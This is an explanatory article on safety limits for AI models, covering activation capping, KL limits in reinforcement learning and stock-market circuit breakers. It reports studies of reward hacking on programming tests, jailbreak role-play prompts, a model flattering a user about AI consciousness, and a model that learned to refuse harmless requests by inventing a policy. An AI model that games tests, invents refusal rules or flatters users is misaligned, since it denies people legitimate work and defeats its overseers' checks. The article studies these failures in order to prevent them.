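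A low projection is only a rough sign of danger. Lu and colleagues opened conversations in 2,750 different ways, using prompts for all the roles, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when the projection after the opening was lower, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A high projection was more informative, because harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. The axis therefore seems to measure whether the model is still in the role that its safety training shaped. Outside that role, its behaviour depends on which character it has taken up.

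Since the danger is at the low end, Lu and colleagues set a minimum:

h becomes h − min(0, p − τ)v

With τ = 5, this raises a projection from 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. A floor along one direction is the same as a cap along the opposite direction, so the comparison with a valve still holds. Lu and colleagues call both capping.

### A floor at the normal reading

To choose the set point, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 sample answers, some from the normal Assistant and some from the other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as set points and applied each one to different bands of layers. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once, perhaps because later layers can undo a correction made at an earlier one. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. The best bands were layers 46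 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with a harmful request, such as a hacker or a conspiracy theorist. With no floor, between 65.3% and 88.5% of them succeeded, depending on the model. The best floors cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%. If 80% of the prompts had worked before, roughly 32% to 40% would still work. This is a large improvement for a change that needs no retraining, but it is too weak to be the only defence against a determined attacker.

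Lu and colleagues also checked whether the floor made the models less capable. They tested the models on 541 problems in following instructions, 1,400 in general knowledge, 1,000 in school mathematics and 171 in emotional intelligence. Performance held up, and a few settings improved it slightly. However, Lu and colleagues picked the best settings using these same tests, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse. The tests also didn't include writing fiction, although requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved the models furthest from the Assistant.

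The 25th percentile is also roughly the average for Assistant answers, which leaves almost no operating margin. If ordinary answers scatter evenly around their average, the program will correct close to half of them.

The chosen setting puts the floor at the typical value, so the cap works more like a pressure regulator, which continuously holds pressure near a target, than like a relief valve. Anthropic's description of capping as a "light-touch" intervention that acts only when activations drift outside the normal range therefore doesn't fit this setting very well. The setting may still be the better design, because most of the corrections are presumably small and the capability tests found little harm. But the developer has to show that the cap works properly in ordinary use, because a faulty regulator affects everyday work as well as emergencies, while a faulty relief valve that discharges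 badly does damage only in an emergency.

One conversation that Lu and colleagues replayed shows the kind of behaviour the floor can prevent. A simulated user talked to Qwen about whether AI systems are conscious. Qwen's answers were guarded at first, but the user kept pushing, and the projection fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen dismissed the concern and wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues then sent the same user messages to Qwen with the floor in place. This time it discussed consciousness cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replay cannot show how a person would have responded to the more cautious answers.

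Nobody in that conversation was trying to break the model's safeguards. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code kept the models near the Assistant end, while talk about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them away from it. The projection depended mostly on the user's latest message and very little on its earlier value, so it tended to return without any intervention when the user went back to practical questions. Lu and colleagues have not tested the floor on a leading commercial model or on one that reasons at length before it answers.

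### Capping reward hacking

Meek and colleagues tested capping on a model that does reason at length, Qwen3.5-27B, and targeted a narrower fault, cheating on programming tests. They took transcripts in which the model had cheated when given contradictory tests from ImpossibleBench. A second model labelled the sentences that moved towards cheating and the sentences that rejected it. They compared the average activations of the two groups to find a direction that points towards cheating. A high projection onto this direction is the dangerous one here, so the limit is a true cap. They applied it only while the model was reasoning, at the single layer where the direction best separated the two kinds of sentence.

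They had a particular reason to try a cap. The projection became erratic shortly before the model cheated, and its highest value over a stretch of tokens predicted a cheating edit better than its average did. A cap cuts off the peaks and leaves the rest alone. For comparison, they also tried a constant push, which adds the same amount to every token whatever the reading:

h becomes h + sv

Here, s is the strength of the push. The other comparison was a page of instructions telling the model to solve tasks honestly and report any that were impossible.

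Each method was tested on 30 contradictory tasks, which the model can pass only by cheating, and on the 30 sound tasks they were made from. The model attempted every task twice, so each percentage below comes from 60 runs. A submission counts as honest if it follows the specification even though it fails the tests.

| Method | Cheated on contradictory tasks | Submitted honestly on contradictory tasks | Solved sound tasks |
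|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Written instructions | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Best constant push | 0% | 92% | 82% |

All the tighter caps clearly reduced cheating, with little change in the share of sound tasks solved. The test is too small to rank the best methods, because their cheating rates of 3%, 2% and 0% represent two runs, one run and none. The 82% solve rate is also only four runs better than the original 75%.

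Counting honest submissions as well as cheats shows that more runs ended in neither when the cap was used. On the contradictory tasks, this share was 13% with no intervention and 25% with the cap at −8. Some runs in which the model might have cheated may therefore have failed to finish instead. With the best constant push, the share was only 8%, possibly because of how Meek and colleagues found the push's direction. They trained it to make the model more likely to write that it would refuse to cheat and submit an honest attempt, rather than deriving it from labelled sentences. It therefore pushed the model towards a permitted alternative as well as away from cheating.

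When Meek and colleagues trained a direction in this way for use with a cap, it also reduced cheating to 3% or less, but the model then solved only 63–70% of the sound tasks.

In theory, a cap should disturb the model less than a constant push because it leaves most tokens unchanged. The results did not show this advantage, and Meek and colleagues acknowledge that the constant push is simpler and has similar effects. Written instructions are simpler still and do not require access to the model's activations, but Meek and colleagues object that instructions are fragile. They added one sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests, and this undid most of the instructions' benefit. They did not test the caps with the same sentence, so the experiment does not show that caps are less fragile.

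The direction also measures more than cheating. Sentences that reject a cheat tend to come when the model is about to submit its work, so a push away from cheating is partly a push towards finishing. The direction evidently has something to do with dishonesty in general, too. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, such as whether a stereo broke before or after its owner posted it. Their strongest push towards cheating raised the share of stories in which the character lied from 33% to 56%, while an equally strong push the other way lowered it only to 27%.

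All these results come from one model, and nearly all from one kind of task. Meek and colleagues used their direction only while running the model, not to train it, because training a model against such a detector can teach it to evade the detector.

### Set points that do not travel

Unlike a pressure of 100 psi, which means the same thing in any boiler, a projection of 5 means different things depending on the model, the layer, the direction and the kind of text. Lu and colleagues found this even within a single model, Qwen. When they replaced the Assistant Axis with the similar direction from their statistical search, the best set point moved from the 25th percentile to the 1st, the best layers were slightly earlier, and the limit prevented fewer harmful answers.

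Language makes a larger difference. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the search for the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using translated prompts. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Two separate searches in English had a similarity of 0.969. For the other languages, similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

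Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's ordinary answers in each language, given without a role to play, with the floor that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. The English average was above the floor, but the averages for all 30 other languages were below it, generally furthest below for the languages with the least text on the web. The floor would therefore leave a typical English answer alone but alter typical answers in the other 30 languages, most of all in languages such as Swahili. A relief valve would have the same problem if it were moved to a plant whose normal pressure is above the valve's set point.

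We don't know whether this would do harm, because Yoo and colleagues did not apply the floor in the other languages. It might even help. Models give harmful answers more readily in languages with little training text, and they offer a possible reason. They measured how far the projection moved between an ordinary answer and a seriously harmful one. Relative to the typical size of the activations, the average distance was 0.080 for widely used languages and 0.057 for the least represented languages, so the model had less far to drift in the least represented languages. These averages cover only two and three languages, respectively.

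The English axis transfers to other languages better than its set points do. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a prompt to play an amoral chatbot. A strong constant push towards the Assistant end cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis worked about as well as the languages' own axes. When they pushed the other way, the languages' own axes produced more harmful help than the English one, but only by 2.1 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer might keep the English axis and recalibrate only the set points. Qwen would need 248 set points, one for each of eight layers in each of 31 languages, plus a rule for conversations that mix languages.

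Meek and colleagues met the same difficulty when they moved from programming to 400 ordinary written requests that a model could answer by gaming the stated criteria. The projections were distributed differently, so they used 91 of the requests to choose new settings and tested on the other 309. With the direction from the programming tasks, a constant push of strength 2 to 8 had cut cheating to 3% or less. On the written requests, a push of strength 24 cut cheating only from 42% to 28%.

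The most effective cap lowered cheating on the written requests to 18%, but the share of garbled or otherwise unusable answers rose from 4% to 8%. This cap used a direction that Meek and colleagues had retrained for those requests. Labelling 91 examples takes little work if a company knows in advance what its model will be doing. But a general chatbot may be asked for code in one message and a cover letter in the next, and a set point chosen for the code may be far too loose or too tight for the letter.

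Developers can make set points less arbitrary by finding where failure begins and working back from there, as engineers do with a pressure vessel. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, did this with a floor during training. They were training a small add-on to make a model describe habits it had picked up from earlier training, and the process could push the activations so far that the model stopped writing coherent English. They therefore found a direction that separates coherent answers from heavily distorted ones, and penalised the add-on only when the reading along that direction fell below a floor. At each layer, they set the floor at the boundary they had observed between coherent and incoherent text. That boundary is fairly easy to find because incoherent text is easy to recognise. A boundary for cheating or persona drift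 would be harder to find, because even deciding whether a single answer has failed takes a careful judge.

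## Limits on how far reinforcement learning may change a model

An activation cap acts on a finished model, one token at a time. Developers also set limits during training, most often on how far the model's behaviour may move from where it started, because the score that guides training becomes less reliable as the model moves further.

### A score in place of human judgement

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, but they cannot ask people to judge the millions of answers it writes during training. Instead, they have people choose between the two answers in a smaller number of pairs, and use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) links scores to choices with the same formula that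 turns a probe's score into a probability, except that z is now the difference between two answers' scores. An answer that scores 2 points more than the other should therefore be chosen 88% of the time. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

The score is only a proxy for what people want. The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between answers of the kind the starting model writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training will then push the language model towards answers far longer than anyone wants. Training deliberately drives the reward model's score up, whereas a classifier's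 score is only used to decide when to stop an answer.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If the trained model gives an answer x with probability P(x), and the starting model gives it with probability Q(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers and is measured in nats. Two identical models have a KL of zero. Suppose the starting model answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often, and the trained model says "yes" 90% of the time. The KL is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

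No program can add up every possible answer, so developers sample answers from the trained model and average the logarithm of P ÷ Q, usually token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that developers do this in several ways and had not systematically studied how the choice affects training. The reading is therefore an estimate, and a sample of a few hundred answers can easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

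KL also measures the size of a change without showing whether it is good or bad. It may be better at predicting another danger, which is that a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL measured on the new task reliably predicted this forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

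### A spring and a stop

A developer can limit KL with a penalty or with a stopping rule. With a penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, training maximises

average reward − w × KL

where w is a weight the developer chooses. Gao and colleagues take the square root of KL, d = √KL, as the distance. The penalty is then wd², and its resistance to further movement is 2wd, which grows in proportion to distance like the pull of a spring. Unlike the compressed spring in a relief valve, though, a KL penalty lets the model move from the first step.

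The model stops changing when moving further would add as much penalty as reward. If the score rises by s for each unit of d, this happens at d = s ÷ 2w. With w = 0.25, the model stops at d = 2 (a KL of 4) when s = 1, and at d = 4 (a KL of 16) when s = 2. A penalty therefore sets no fixed maximum, and a flaw in the reward model that gives unusually high scores will move the model unusually far.

A stopping rule ends training at a KL of 4 in both cases and has no effect before that. Like a rupture disk, it does not reset after it acts. But developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they can undo an overshoot by going back to an earlier copy. If they can tell which copy was best, they lose only computing time.

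Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve true quality. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues needed a cheap measure of true quality, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check much smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

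The simplest form of optimisation they tested was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL has an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a KL of 4. The gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. The table shows R for α = 1 and two illustrative values of β.

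| Stopping point | Answers to choose from | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL = 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| KL = 4 | about 150 | 1 | 0 |
| KL = 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

The best stopping point is a KL of 4 if β = 0.25 and a KL of 1 if β = 0.5. In the second case, continuing to 4 eliminates the whole gain. A developer who doesn't know β has good reason to stop early, because in this example stopping at 1 gives up at most a quarter of the possible gain, while stopping at 9 may leave the model worse than when it started.

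The right set point depends mainly on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the language model mattered little, since performance peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The curve depends on the optimisation method. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, the peak is at a KL of about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 400 for β = 0.25. These coefficients are again only illustrative, but a modest error in β can move the set point a long way. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

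Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a way to adjust the set point to the data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. The limit should therefore grow with ln M, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further optimisation.

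Aouad and colleagues tested how the formula depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed √(ln M) closely, although ln M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model and did not test the rule in reinforcement learning. The full formula also depends on how much can be learned about other prompts from a comparison for one prompt. Developers rarely know this, so the formula is a better guide to how a set point should change than to where it should start.

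Over-optimisation still occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models rewarded for meeting the items on a written checklist. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Some imperfect proxies don't produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. A KL limit would only hold back useful training in that case.

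### An exploit that costs almost no KL

The case for a KL limit depends on the assumption that a model must move a long way before it does much damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can be false. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain odd answer once in a million times, and the reward model wildly overrates it. Training raises its frequency to 1% and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. The KL is

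0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats

If this exploit scores 1,000 and ordinary answers score around 0, the average score rises by 10. The exploit has become 10,000 times more common, but its contribution to KL is only the logarithm of that factor, about 9.2, multiplied by 1%, the share of answers affected.

A stopping rule set at 4 nats would not stop training until about a third of all answers used the exploit. A penalty would need a weight above 120 to outweigh the gain from even the 1%. At that weight, an honest improvement that required 4 nats would have to add almost 500 points to the score to outweigh the penalty. Developers often adjust the weight automatically to hold KL near a target, much as a pressure regulator holds pressure, but this doesn't help when the exploit barely changes KL.

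A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if extreme overratings become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches that score within the limit but is hardly better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can rise without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty.

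The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. In one of them, their search for an exploit found a text that scored only about 1.9 points above average, and that text was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a divergence of more than 13 nats. The 1,000-point exploit is therefore hypothetical, although they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem shows that a model using such an exploit exists, not that training will find it. Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a one-in-a-million answer until the model has produced it.

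A reward model can be unsafe even when its errors have light tails. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in ordinary experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because errors depend on true quality. Features that earn undeserved points, such as excessive length, also make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL limits alone cannot explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

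A limit on the reward deals with extreme scores more directly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly and then levels off below a fixed maximum. If no answer can earn more than 5 points, using the exploit in 1% of answers adds at most 0.05 to the average. The exploit may still earn as much as the best honest answer, but it no longer outweighs hundreds of them. Kwa and colleagues warn that such a cap can mislead training when extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with capped rewards would not learn to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

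The way a program adds up the KL penalty may also let a model earn rewards with little penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without known answers, in which the model attempts a problem several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. Because the penalty is summed over every token, changing the reasoning would incur it at hundreds of tokens, while changing only the final answer incurs it at a few. The model therefore incurs the least penalty for the reward by making its final answers agree and leaving its reasoning mostly unchanged, whether or not the agreed answer is right.

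### Stopping when the proxy slows down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that uses a different measurement. They describe a model's behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often the model takes each action in each situation. Each reward corresponds to the direction in which moving the point raises that reward fastest. The directions for the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle θ.

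The possible behaviours fill a region with flat walls. Training first moves the point straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. When the point reaches a wall, it slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that new direction is at an angle φ to the proxy's, each unit of movement raises the proxy by only cos φ times the fastest possible rate. In the worst case the true reward lies a further θ away, so it may start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. At exactly 90°, cos φ equals sin θ, which gives the rule:

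stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ × its fastest possible rate

Training should stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below 50% of its maximum if θ is 30°, or below about 17% if θ is 10°.

The rule doesn't require measuring the true reward, but the developer has to know an upper bound on θ. If the assumed angle is too small, training may continue too long, and in the worst case the rule gives no protection. Assuming too large an angle is safe but may stop training earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements if available.

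They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule and the correct θ, this never happened, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most of them would still be rising. For a language model, the coordinates would have to cover every partial text it might write, so a developer could only estimate them from samples.

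Developers who can measure true quality from time to time have a simpler option. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that stops a training job after several declines in a row on a separate evaluation and keeps the best saved copy. In a simulator, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs. A small mathematical example in *Critical-State RL* (2026) suggests that slight delays in stopping matter little. True reward peaked at 0.565 around step 10. A rule based on the true reward stopped training at step 9 on average, with a reward of 0.560, and one based on the proxy stopped it at step 19, with 0.547. By step 60, the reward had dropped to 0.449.

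The separate evaluation must also be hard to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models against language-model judges and used a stronger judge to measure true quality. When the training judges scored immediately, the stronger judge's scores showed the usual rise and fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores kept rising along with theirs.

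When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, a third judge chose this model's answers over those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A stopping rule that relied on either judge would not have halted training.

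### Reasoning models without a KL limit

*DAPO* (2025), a method for training models that reason at length before answering, drops the KL penalty because such models have to change a great deal during training. It also replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. A program can check mathematical answers against this rule, which leaves much less room for error in the reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also removed the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable.

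Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracies before training were 3.0% and 37.5%. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a small language model that was given the right answer and judged the response.

| Source of reward | Model size | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
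|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, training the larger model without a limit almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems, because the model learned to get high scores by adding stray brackets and formatting tags. The need for a KL limit depends largely on how easily the model can get reward without doing the task.

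The last column shows that a developer can protect training without limiting how far the model moves. Gradient regularisation discourages the model from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a proxy's errors often form such narrow peaks, as when odd formatting makes a judge accept a wrong answer. The model could still exploit a broad error, which overrates a whole class of answers equally.

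Removing the penalty sometimes fails even when a program can check the answers. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about space and distance easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. In mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a weight of 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. A weight that suits one task can evidently be far too large or too small for another.

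A penalty can also preserve faults that the model had at the start. In the experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the checker accepted some cheats along with correct answers. Under some conditions, training reduced the share of cheats on its own. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 in those conditions kept the model at its original mixture of honest answers and cheats, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

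Another problem is that KL, in the direction developers usually measure it, rises little when a model stops using some of its methods. If the starting model uses four methods of solving a problem equally often and the trained model uses only one of them, the KL is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that this is why ordinary penalties in long reasoning training failed to keep models from abandoning useful lines of reasoning. A much heavier penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

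One compromise is to move the point from which the program measures distance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty increasingly dominated training until the model almost stopped improving. Its remedy was to periodically replace the starting model with a recent copy of the model in training. This resets the KL to zero without changing the model being trained. If each of ten stages moves the model by d = 2 in the same direction, the measured KL never exceeds 4, but the model ends up at a distance of 20 from the original, which corresponds to a KL of 400.

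The resets can nevertheless improve the result. In a test on summarising forum posts, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a small model's success rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by the gold reward model. Weakening the penalty did not achieve as much. The researchers attribute the difference to the long training between resets, which gave the model time to settle where the reward model was more accurate. A developer who uses resets but also wants a firm limit can keep a second measurement of how far the model has moved from the original.

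Other methods limit particular faults instead of distance. *IR³* (2026) proposes a ceiling on estimated reward hacking, with a penalty that rises when the estimate is above the ceiling and falls when it is below, like a thermostat. This works only if the model does not learn to hack rewards in ways the estimate misses.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) updates the list of faults as training proceeds. A language model periodically reads the latest answers and writes penalties for faults that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies them to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered performance on outside tests. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and produced better models.

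## Trading halts in stock markets

Limits on a single model do not cover harm that many AI systems cause together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers economies in which many agents buy services from one another inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems. As one safeguard, it proposes circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too far.

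These halts would depend on volatility, sudden increases in how often agents transact with one another, the rate at which agents create new tools, and whether one group of agents is taking an abnormal share of resources. The program would first raise transaction costs or restrict requests for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market. Its strongest response would be to pause all non-essential activity across the system. Full operation would resume only after overseers had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also proposes tiered circuit breakers, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action to give providers and regulators more time to respond.

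Tomašev and colleagues suggest no set points, but stock exchanges have used numerical ones since 1988. Traders know these set points in advance, and their own trades produce the reading that is compared with them, which is rarely the case with other limits.

### How the US halts work

The reading that triggers a halt is the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies' shares. A computer recalculates it every second and compares it with the previous day's close. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms, a fall of 7% halts trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

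Traders can enter and cancel many orders during a halt. After the 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange holds an auction that matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price, and then ordinary trading resumes. The 7% level triggered halts four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and each time every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end.

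Trading can resume after a halt even if prices have not recovered. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% level one second after the market opened. Trading resumed 15 minutes later at lower prices, and the index was at one point down 12.18%. A relief valve stays open until the pressure has dropped by the blowdown, but a valve built like the US halt would close after 15 minutes at any pressure. The once-a-day rule, rather than a blowdown, prevents chatter. After the first halt, the index can cross 7% any number of times that day without causing another, and the next halt comes at 13%. RATION's thresholds for agents, which rise after every intervention, work in much the same way.

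A timer makes more sense for reopening a stock market than for closing a relief valve. Prices may have fallen 7% because companies are worth less, in which case they should stay down. The halt is meant to give people time to gather information and place orders calmly, so reopening should not depend on prices recovering.

But a halt gives the pressure to sell no outlet. Steam that has left a boiler no longer presses on it, whereas a shareholder who wanted to sell before the halt may want to just as much afterwards. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) studies a related rule, under which a share's price may move by at most 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% in a day. As its title indicates, the excess held back by such a limit affects later trading.

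The halt also takes effect later in some markets than in others. In March 2020, staff at CME, where futures on the index are traded, learned of each halt on a conference call and then had to stop trading by hand. That took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded. Unlike a relief valve, the options exchanges could undo overshoot, and they cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began.

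### China's four days

China proposed its own market-wide halt in September 2015, after the main Shanghai index lost more than 40% that summer, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The rule took effect at the start of January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index was down 7% seven minutes after the market reopened. On 7 January the index hit both levels again, and this time the fall from 5% to 7% took one minute, DW reported. The exchanges traded for less than 15 minutes that day.

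That evening the securities regulator suspended the scheme. It said that the halts had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute. In valve terms, the Chinese market had almost no operating margin. The rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to the same bulletin.

Analysts also complained that the two levels were too close together, according to Reuters' *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* (2016). The United States had made a similar mistake. Its first rules set the levels in points of the Dow Jones index, so each level became a smaller percentage as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall, by then only 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. The market reopened at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 it had fallen to the second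 level and closed for the day. The table shows how much further prices had to fall after the first halt to trigger the second.

| Rule | First level | Second level | Further fall needed | Effect of second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | 12% | 19% | 8.0% | two-hour halt |
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% | one-hour halt, or closure late in the day |
| US, 1998 | 10% | 20% | 11.1% | halt of one or two hours, or closure after 2 p.m. |
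| US, since 2013 | 7% | 13% | 6.5% | 15-minute halt |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | closure for the day |

Whenever the gap between the first and second halt levels was below 3 percentage points, the first halt was followed by the second on the same day. None of the four halts in March 2020, when the gap was wider, was followed by a second. This is partly because the market has to fall further to reach a more distant level. The lowest points on those four days were 8.01%, 9.58%, 12.18% and 9.83% below the previous close, so a second level at 9% would have tripped on three of them, even if no trader had reacted to it.

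Traders may well react to an approaching halt, though. The first halt in the Chinese market was meant to calm people, but it also gave them 15 minutes to prepare their orders. When the market reopened, down 5%, anyone who needed to sell that day knew that another small fall would trigger a second halt and lock them in until the next morning.

### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of an expected halt to draw prices towards the level that triggers it. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by this evening. It can spread its sales over the day if the market is down 1%, but if the market is down 6% and trading halts at 7%, it may be unable to sell later, so it sells immediately. That lowers the price, which brings the halt closer and gives the next seller the same reason to hurry. Lower prices also attract buyers, however, and some traders may prefer to wait for the halt and think,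 both of which slow the fall. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 model, the effect can arise even if nobody panics. Two investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. One judges the growth correctly, while the other's opinion shifts with recent news and so is the more pessimistic after bad news. Without a halt, the share price is the average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimist borrows money to hold extra shares, and can do so safely by selling some whenever the price drops.

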